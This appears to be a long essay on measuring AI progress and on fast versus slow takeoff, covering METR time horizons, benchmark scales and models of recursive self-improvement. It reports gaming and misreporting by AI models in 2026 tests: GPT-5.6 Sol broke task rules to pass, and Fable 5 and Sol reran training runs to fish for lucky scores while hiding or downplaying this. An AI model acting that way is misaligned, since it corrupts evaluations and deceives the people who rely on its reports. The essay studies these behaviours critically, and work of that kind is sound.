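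The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

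The uncertainty is worse for the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a likely range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The range is so wide because METR had few tasks that long and often had to guess how long a person would need. In January, Cotra had predicted that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought that prediction was much too conservative. METR warned in May that its tasks could no longer reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

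Cheating makes the problem worse. In a June evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes broke the rules of a task to pass it. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. A reader who saw only the second number would think the model's abilities had jumped suddenly.

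In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. The rest of the title is a warning that measurement is becoming more difficult. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that exponential growth continued for some abilities, but that models were weaker where the work needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

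### Half the time and four times in five

A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, so METR also calculates the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. According to the METR figures in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), this was 25 minutes for GPT-5, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%.

The drop is larger than the ten-step example predicts. If mistakes occurred at random with the same chance at every step, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes. A better explanation is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for a machine. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

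Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 26 AI systems and found that when a system attempted the same task several times, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts had been independent. So running a model again often doesn't help, and users have to learn which tasks it can't do.

METR says the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. If the 50% horizon stays 5.5 times as long as the 80% horizon, as it is for GPT-5, and both double every 129 days, models released about ten months after a given model will have an 80% horizon equal to the earlier model's 50% horizon.

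METR does not publish a 99% horizon, the length of task a model can complete 99% of the time, because measuring it would require far more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. Extending GPT-5's curve that far gives a horizon of about half a minute. It also suggests a delay of nearly three years between completing a task half the time and completing it 99% of the time. This is a rough extrapolation, but it shows how the date a machine reaches "human level" at a job could vary widely depending on how often it is allowed to fail.

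Horizons shrink again when they are measured on real work instead of benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on internal research tasks. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those the companies measured.

### Crashing waves and rising tides

If an AI's success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer, each improvement makes a narrow band of tasks suddenly possible. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, call this pattern a crashing wave and contrast it with a rising tide, in which success rates improve by a similar amount for tasks of every length.

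To find out whether abilities more often arrive suddenly or by degrees, researchers had 41 language models attempt examples of more than 6,000 tasks from the US government's list of occupational tasks. Experienced workers then rated the results from 1 to 9, where 7 meant that a manager would accept the work without edits. For a task ten times as long, the chance of an acceptable result fell by only about 7 percentage points from an average of 60%. The fall is far steeper on METR's tasks, where GPT-5's two horizons imply that multiplying the length by ten would cut its success rate from 50% to about 13%.

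Mertens and colleagues suggest that the slope depends on how many steps rely on earlier ones. A bug in a program can break everything after it, while a poor paragraph in a long report doesn't affect the others. Their results support gradual improvement in written office work, but they had GPT-4 screen out tasks on which a language model would save little time. This screening was more likely to remove tasks that machines can't yet do at all, where abilities might still arrive suddenly.

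Their data also show how the choice of measure can make a modest improvement look dramatic. Between spring 2024 and summer 2025, success on tasks lasting about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% to 70%. Because success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, the same gain lets a newer model match the older one's success rate on tasks about forty times as long. They estimate that the task length models can handle at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, faster than METR's estimate.

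### Joining benchmarks into one scale

Most benchmarks are too hard for any model at first and too easy a year or two later, so none can show a long trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. The research group Epoch AI uses the same method for its Capabilities Index. The formula is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

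where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s says how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests. Suppose s is 1 for two benchmarks. Model A scores 50% on the easy one and 10% on the hard one, so the hard one must be 2.2 units more difficult. Model B scores 90% on the hard one, which puts it 2.2 units above that benchmark's difficulty and 4.4 units above Model A. Model B would be expected to score about 99% on the easy benchmark, which it never took. A computer finds the values that best fit all 1,324 known scores at once.

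GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The method does not use dates, so it does not force the trend to be a straight line.

Steady growth on the joint scale can look abrupt on any one test. On a benchmark with a steep s of 5, a model family improving by 0.55 units a year would score 6% a year before its ability matched the benchmark's difficulty and 94% a year after. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose even faster during 2026, perhaps partly for the same reason. Not every benchmark follows this pattern, however. When Krakauer fitted curves to the best scores over time, those for graduate-level science followed an S-shape, but a straight line was a better fit for competition mathematics.

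A single index number cannot adequately describe a model whose abilities are uneven. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted at programming and worse on a test using images. The index would also not show a sudden gain in an ability that no benchmark covers.

### Whether progress has sped up

Ho and colleagues looked for a date when the trend changed and found one in April 2024. The best models gained 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 afterwards. This is weak evidence on its own, because the method also wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in synthetic data that had none. But METR's horizons also began doubling faster in 2024, and Krakauer's general factor began growing faster around the middle of that year. These measures cover many of the same models, so they aren't fully independent, but a real change seems more likely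 than not. Ho and colleagues link it to models trained to reason at length before answering.

A second acceleration may have followed. In November 2026, METR published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after the company gave it access to internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main estimate that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a likely range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

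The publicly available data can be read in more than one way. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change in the rate of progress, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reader replotted the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fit the data well. With so few models, it is hard to distinguish a jump from faster progress.

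The size of a jump in ability depends on the scale used to measure it. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that each degree Celsius adds the same amount of warmth, but no measure of AI has equal steps like this. Steady growth of 0.55 units a year on Epoch's scale corresponds to exponential growth in hours on METR's. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were about equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both gains look the same on METR's graph because both are tenfold.

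The claim that "AI jumped above its trend" is incomplete until someone specifies the scale. People can avoid this problem by measuring consequences instead, such as prices, jobs or deaths, which have their own units.

### The case that nobody will see a threshold

Andrej Karpathy doubts that the effects of AGI will reveal a sudden arrival. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had looked for computers and the iPhone in the record of economic output and found no trace of either. Both changed daily life, but they spread so gradually that growth continued at about the same rate. Karpathy expects the same of AI, which he sees as another stage in centuries of automation. If he is right, people looking back from 2050 could still be unable to say which year AGI arrived.

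Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 essay called *AGI is not a milestone*. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first test was an unmistakable event with immediate consequences for the war. If a company announced AGI, they argue, little would happen until other people found uses for it, redesigned their work and changed their rules. Factory owners had electric motors for decades before most of them gained much, because they first had to rebuild factories laid out around a single steam engine. If effects depend on adoption, no level of ability produces them by itself, so knowing that a system is an AGI does little to help a government or business decide what to do next.

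Genewein and colleagues expect much larger effects than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but they also doubt that there will be a single step and think a series of transformative changes may be more likely. They estimate that better hardware, greater investment and more efficient methods together increase effective computing power about tenfold each year, and the efficiency gains come mostly from many small improvements.

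### When practice changed quickly

People sometimes adopt a new technique quickly. In January 1845 the dentist Horace Wells demonstrated laughing gas to an audience in Boston, but the patient cried out and the doctors were unimpressed. In October 1846 William Morton used ether in the same city, and the patient lay quietly through the operation. By the end of December a surgeon in London had amputated a leg under ether. Painless surgery had become reliable, and surgeons across the Atlantic had adopted it within about two months.

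Antiseptic surgery, which Joseph Lister described in 1867, took a generation to spread, although it saved more lives than ether. Surgeons had to change their habits all day long, and the benefit appeared only later, as infections that didn't happen. With ether, surgeons could operate much as before, and everyone in the room could see that it worked.

Whether AI spreads quickly, as ether did, or slowly, as antisepsis did, probably depends on how much people have to reorganise to use it. A model that needs special software and rewritten procedures resembles the electric motor, which factories had to reorganise around. A model that can take over a remote worker's account requires far less reorganisation, and its supplier can improve it everywhere overnight.

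Small gains in reliability can also have large effects. Suppose it costs $20 to have a person check each piece of a machine's work, and an undetected mistake costs $1,000. Checking is worth the money as long as the machine fails more than 2% of the time. The firm would therefore keep the checker when the failure rate falls from 30% to 10%, but would have no reason to do so once it falls from 3% to 1%.

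A steady fall in price can also produce a sudden change. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls by a factor of four each year. If a job now costs $1,000 by machine and $50 by hand, at that rate the machine will still be more expensive after two years, at about $63. A year later it will cost about $16, and every firm that buys the service will get that price at once.

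These cases show that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is too strong if it means that no level of ability can have sudden effects. Karpathy's point about the economy as a whole is harder to answer, because sudden local changes can add up to a smooth curve. American telephone companies usually replaced a city's switchboard operators with automatic dialling in a single night, but they went city by city, so the national change took nearly sixty years, from about 1920 until the Bell System converted its last exchange in 1978.

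Employers also have different thresholds, so the same model may be good enough for one and useless to another. Epoch AI recently tried six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the two at the top of its index, on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

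## Arguments for and against a sudden rise past human level

Steady trends in AI may not continue if AI systems begin to do most of the research that improves them, a process called recursive self-improvement. Some researchers expect this process to take AI from about human level to far beyond it within months, while others expect it to take decades. They call this transition a fast or slow takeoff, depending on its length.

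### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codes, sketched such a rise in 1962 in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then build one with the intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and one with the intelligence of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good thought science would then advance far faster than ever before, and guessed that this would happen in 1978.

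In 1965 Good turned the sketch into an argument, in a paper called *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every person, however clever, at all intellectual activities. The argument has four steps:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
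4. Those machines could design better ones still, so there would be an "intelligence explosion".

The first premise is stronger than necessary, because a machine that was superhuman at designing AI and poor at everything else could start the same process. The second premise is hard to dispute.

The third step is less secure, because a machine that is better than any one engineer may still be worse than the thousands who built it. But its owners could narrow that gap by running many copies.

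The fourth step is the weakest, because "better" leaves open how much better. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine improves on the last, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, likewise argue that an explosion need not follow if new ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

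In 1962, Good considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it unlikely. He also noted that a selfish machine might not design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead.

### The argument from evolution

Good pointed out that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. Since the human stage was so short, it may also have been easy.

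Yudkowsky and others later made this argument by comparing people with apes. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated perhaps seven million years ago, and the human brain is about three times as large as the chimpanzee's but has much the same structure. Yet people have travelled to the Moon, while chimpanzees use simple tools such as sticks for catching termites. If a modest change in brains had such a large effect, a modest change in an AI system might too.

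Paul Christiano replied in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*, that evolution selected chimpanzees for finding food, avoiding predators and raising young, not for doing science or developing technology. Large, easy improvements in scientific ability could therefore go unmade for millions of years, until changes that helped for other reasons happened to produce them. AI developers are always looking for useful abilities, so they should find the easy improvements early and leave fewer big jumps for later.

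This reply seems right about improvements that developers know to look for. They can still overlook a good idea for years, as they arguably did with training models to reason at length. That idea sped up progress, but the gain was far smaller than the difference between a chimpanzee and a person.

The timing of human progress also counts against the argument from evolution. People with brains about as large as modern ones lived by hunting and gathering for most of the last 300,000 years. Genewein and colleagues attribute the recent growth of human abilities much more to culture and the division of labour than to genes. For example, Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had had to grow his own food, even with the right books.

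Language models start out with much of that written culture, so they may already have the benefit that people took so long to accumulate. But Genewein and colleagues note that AI systems can share what they learn far more quickly than people can, and that developers can change an AI's design much faster than evolution changes genes. The human case is therefore a poor guide to whether takeoff would be fast or slow.

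### One project or the whole world

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about takeoff on a blog in 2008, and again in 2011 at a debate hosted by the trading firm Jane Street. Patel (2026) mentions in *Noam Brown* that the firm planned to return to the question in October 2026 with four new speakers.

Yudkowsky thought one project might find a few deep insights about intelligence, and that its AI could then improve itself so quickly that it outpaced the rest of the world. Hanson thought ability consists mostly of a huge number of small pieces of knowledge, which many organisations develop, copy and sell to one another. Farming and industry had each made the economy grow much faster, but no single farm or factory had taken over the world. He expected AI to speed up growth in a similar way, across many firms at once.

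Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how concentrated the change would be as well as how fast. The leading AI systems have come from large companies with enormous data centres, and most gains in efficiency have come from many small improvements, which is closer to what Hanson expected. But one general method of learning has replaced much separately engineered knowledge, which fits Yudkowsky's view better.

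Christiano defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now, so even a slow takeoff would bring the fastest growth in the history of the world economy. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because somebody will usually build a slightly worse version of any powerful machine first, and people will put it to use.

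World output may respond late to advances in AI, however. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano now sees a one-in-three chance, if nothing slows development, of a superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year. The world economy is nowhere near doubling in four years. If such a system appeared in 2027 and doubled output in 2028, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's measure, but if firms took decades to use it, the takeoff could count as slow even if the system had arrived suddenly.

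### The simplest feedback model

The disagreement about speed becomes clearer with a little algebra. Let A be the level of AI, and R the total amount of research that has gone into it so far. The simplest model has two assumptions:

A = R^r

research done per month = c × A

The number r measures the returns to research. If R doubles, A doubles when r is 1 and quadruples when r is 2. The second assumption means that AI does all the research, and that AI that is twice as good does it twice as fast. The constant c only sets the starting speed.

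Take r = 2. For A to double, R has to grow by a factor of 1.41, since 1.41 squared is 2. The next doubling needs 1.41 times as much new research as the one before, but the AI now works twice as fast, so it takes 1.41 ÷ 2 = 0.71 times as long. For any r, each doubling takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the previous one. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
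|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 24 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third doubling | 48 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | 1,023 years | 10 years | 40 months |

With r = 1, growth is exponential. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows. With r = 2, successive doublings take 12 months, 8.5 months, 6 months and so on. These times add up to 12 ÷ (1 − 0.71), or about 41 months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into that period. According to Genewein and colleagues, Ray Solomonoff first discussed this kind of growth in self-improving AI in 1985.

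Nothing can become infinitely capable in 41 months, so the model must break down before then. Genewein and colleagues expect an S-shaped curve, in which growth speeds up and later levels off. The model can't be used to predict where growth levels off, because it doesn't include physical limits. Good's argument holds only if r is above 1 for at least a while.

The model also leaves out computing power and experiments. Suppose researchers spend half their time thinking and writing code, and the other half waiting for experiments to run on a fixed number of processors. An infinitely fast AI programmer would then only double the pace of research. Training some large models also currently takes three months or more, and some tasks may still need a person.

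Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses a more careful version of the same loop. It holds computing power constant and adds the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research. Much of the recent debate is about whether software can keep improving quickly on the same hardware, because the loop in such a model can run on better software alone, without new factories or chips.

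### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers need a way to measure A. They usually use efficiency, meaning how little computing a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If research and efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts these rates at 0.92 and 0.86 a year on a logarithmic scale, which means efficiency improves about 2.5-fold each year while research grows about 2.4-fold. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives an r of about 1.07. The 0.92 combines four estimates. The estimate closest to the right quantity is based on how much computing open models need to answer graduate-level science questions. It is 1.17, which would give an r of 1.36.

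Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite higher central estimates of r, between 1.2 and 1.9, for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if AI did all the research, r stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

The speed of the rise depends heavily on how far r is above 1. In the simple model, with a first doubling of 12 months, the series of doublings ends after 3.6 years if r is 1.9, after 9 years if it is 1.2 and after 23 years if it is 1.07. Even a small error in the data could change the forecast from explosive growth to growth that gradually slows.

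The data are too poor to rule out such an error. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* found few frequent measurements of software progress. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, attribute much of the disagreement between experts to flawed data and models.

One difficulty is deciding what counts as research input. The figure of 0.86 measures only the growth of laboratories' staff, not of their computing. The computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold each year, a rate of 1.39 on the same logarithmic scale. If computing for experiments grew equally fast and were the only input that mattered, r would fall to 0.92 ÷ 1.39, or about 0.66. Both this assumption and ignoring computing altogether are extreme.

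Cunningham and colleagues estimate the combined effect of two feedback loops. In one, existing algorithms affect the search for new ones, which may get harder as the easy discoveries run out. In the other, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then contributes to research. They estimate that progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips if each extra point on Epoch's Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They put the increase per point since the launch of coding agents at roughly 9%. The feedback therefore does not yet appear strong enough to sustain itself, though they think it has been getting stronger.

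### Whether researchers can do without more computing

If a company suddenly had ten times as many researchers but no more processors, its progress might speed up a lot or hardly at all. The researchers could choose better experiments and learn more from small ones. But if a new method's benefits appear only in an enormous training run, most of them would have to wait for processors.

Economists treat this as a question of whether labour can replace computing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that an explosion requires labour to replace computing fairly easily and AI to improve faster than new ideas become harder to find. Their baseline estimate is that labour can replace computing. Chan and colleagues warn that the limited data suggest it cannot if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers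 can already predict some results from very small experiments, but nobody knows how far this will work.

The history of AI software offers evidence for both sides. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year. This is good evidence that software can improve quickly. But computing also grew rapidly over those years, and they point out that progress in algorithms has historically depended on that growth. Developers may need less computing for a given model because they used so much computing to work out how to build it.

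### Tests of AI doing AI research

All these models concern a time when AI does the research, and two experiments in 2026 tested how close that time is.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a training method. Epoch AI compared their work with a recent method, devised by people, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that method. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

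On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its approach also slowed training. Adjusting for the slowdown reduces this to 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs, so that chance would eventually produce a good score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them at all.

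Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, showed signs of having memorised the human method but still could not match it. Astra came closest, by rebuilding part of the method without acknowledging the source. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but stopped after several bad results. The difficulty therefore lay partly in carrying out an idea, not only in coming up with one.

The second experiment, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), had no single score to improve. The team took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and processors for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

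The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clearly rejected, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested promising ideas on tiny or artificial datasets and then dropped them. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half their money. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same faults.

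The reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this, but chose these reviewers because ordinary conference reviewing is so erratic. When one leading conference used two committees, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Two papers and one invented method are a small sample, and better models have appeared since. Still, in both experiments the models were much better at engineering than at judging what was worth doing.

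### A faster laboratory without a full researcher

An AI can speed up good researchers without being a good independent researcher itself. The best evidence of this is METR's study of Anthropic, which found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 employees. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But the speed-up falls from about 2x to 1.4x when the analysis includes models from other companies, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

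Anthropic's figures show how far a company can automate its work without an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code there rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. The share of research work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If writing code had been the whole job, the pace should have risen far more than twofold. Other parts of the work, such as waiting for experiments, evidently still take time.

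Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that this will change soon because AI research resembles the mathematics that machines now do well. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a machine that only proves theorems gives them part of what they want. AI companies mostly want to know whether a new method works, and they can find out by trying it. Patel therefore thinks a machine with great persistence and wide knowledge could make rapid progress without asking profound questions. He cites a researcher's argument that people could have invented the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, two years earlier because its main components already existed.

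The argument is plausible, but Epoch's test is some evidence against it. The models failed to invent a better training method, even with a measurable score and plenty of computing, and this is the kind of task Patel has in mind. Answers in AI research are also easier to fake than proofs, because a proof checker rejects every false proof. A useless training method can get a good score by luck, so people have to spend time checking the results.

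### Several routes and several obstacles

Genewein and colleagues think that AI could pass from human level to superintelligence by four routes, which may all operate at once. Developers could keep increasing computing power, data and model size. They could discover a very different method. Large groups of AI agents could become more capable than any of their members, as companies and universities do. Or AI could improve itself through a feedback loop.

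The third route shows why judging AI by the ability of an individual system can be misleading. Even if no AI ever became cleverer than a typical person, the owners of an AI could still run millions of copies of it at high speed and let them share what they learned. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that such a collective would be a step from AGI to superintelligence. However, copies of the same model may lack the variety of skills that makes human groups so effective.

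They also list seven things that could slow progress, each with something that might offset it.

| Obstacle | How it could slow progress | What might offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | people write new text too slowly to train ever larger models | simulations, text from AI, learning by trial and error |
| Money and resources | investment, chips and energy cannot keep growing as fast | income from AI, more efficient systems |
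| Current methods | neural networks may never reach AGI | new methods, which weaker AI may help to find |
| Harder research | the easy discoveries run out | better hypotheses and fewer wasted experiments |
| Borrowed concepts | models trained on human ideas may be unable to form new ones | large groups of AI systems, learning from direct experience |
| Evaluation | nobody has a reliable way to score general ability above the human level | AI that helps to write and mark tests |
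| Deliberate slowdown | accidents, misuse or public anger lead to limits | competition between companies and countries |

Evaluation is an especially serious problem for the feedback loop. An AI that redesigns itself needs a way to test whether the new version is better, and if the test is poor, the AI may improve only at the test. The reruns in Epoch's experiment are a small example of this.

Of the four routes, the growth of ever larger models would suffer most from a shortage of data or chips, while a more efficient method might avoid much of the harm. Progress could therefore stall on one route while it continued on another. This helps explain why Genewein and colleagues find a series of large changes more apt than a single leap, though they do not rule out an explosion.

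### Erdil and Kokotajlo

In November 2026 Dwarkesh Patel brought together two researchers who disagree about that explosion. Ege Erdil works at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid takeoff. According to figures that Todd cites, events have so far moved at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. Patel expected a debate but found that the two agreed about a lot (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026).

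Their main disagreement is about the loop that runs on software alone. Erdil describes it as better AI making increasingly efficient use of a fixed pool of computing and a roughly fixed amount of real data. A true explosion requires these gains to continue through many factors of ten before they run out, so that something like ten years of progress fits into six months. Erdil put the chance of this within three years at 10 to 20%, because the evidence does not justify more.

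Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027. He thought progress would then probably accelerate a great deal, and that today's weaknesses, such as the vast amount of data that models need, would disappear fairly quickly because the automated researchers would work on them. Erdil's median date for full automation of work is 2040.

Kokotajlo's reply about weaknesses is reasonable if the AIs doing the research are good enough to fix them. But poor judgement about research is one of those weaknesses, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment did not fix it when reviewers pointed out the results. People would have to solve most or all of that problem first.

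The two forecasts are closer than they look. A 20% chance of an explosion means odds of four to one against, so one piece of evidence four times as likely to appear if an explosion is coming than if it isn't would raise the chance to 50%. Both men also thought even Erdil's figure was high enough to require a serious plan.

### Observations that would favour each side

New tests of invention could provide such evidence fairly soon. If models matched several human methods that they had never seen, and reported their results honestly, full automation would look much closer. If they became far better programmers over the next two years but still failed these tests, judgement would look like a separate obstacle that more coding practice does not remove.

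A company could also test directly whether research can advance without more computing power by giving some teams a tenth of their usual processors for several months and comparing their discoveries with those of other teams. If the teams with fewer processors discovered nearly as much, an AI workforce on a fixed stock of chips could probably make rapid progress. A large drop in discoveries would support Erdil's view. A power shortage that stopped a company's computing from growing would provide a cruder test.

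Outsiders need better information to follow the loop as it develops. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI, and how much AI contributes to the research. Ho (2026), in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, suggests rating more than sixty research tasks from 0 to 5 by how far AI has automated them. A few tasks that stayed near 0 while the rest approached 5 would be likely bottlenecks.

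Steadily shrinking doubling times would be the most direct sign that r is above 1, but only if staff and computing were not also growing faster. A company that doubles its budget every year can speed up even if r is well below 1.

World output would be a late indicator. If it doubled over four years without having doubled in any single year, takeoff would have been slow by Christiano's test. In a fast takeoff, economic statistics might show no clear sign until the machines were far beyond human level.
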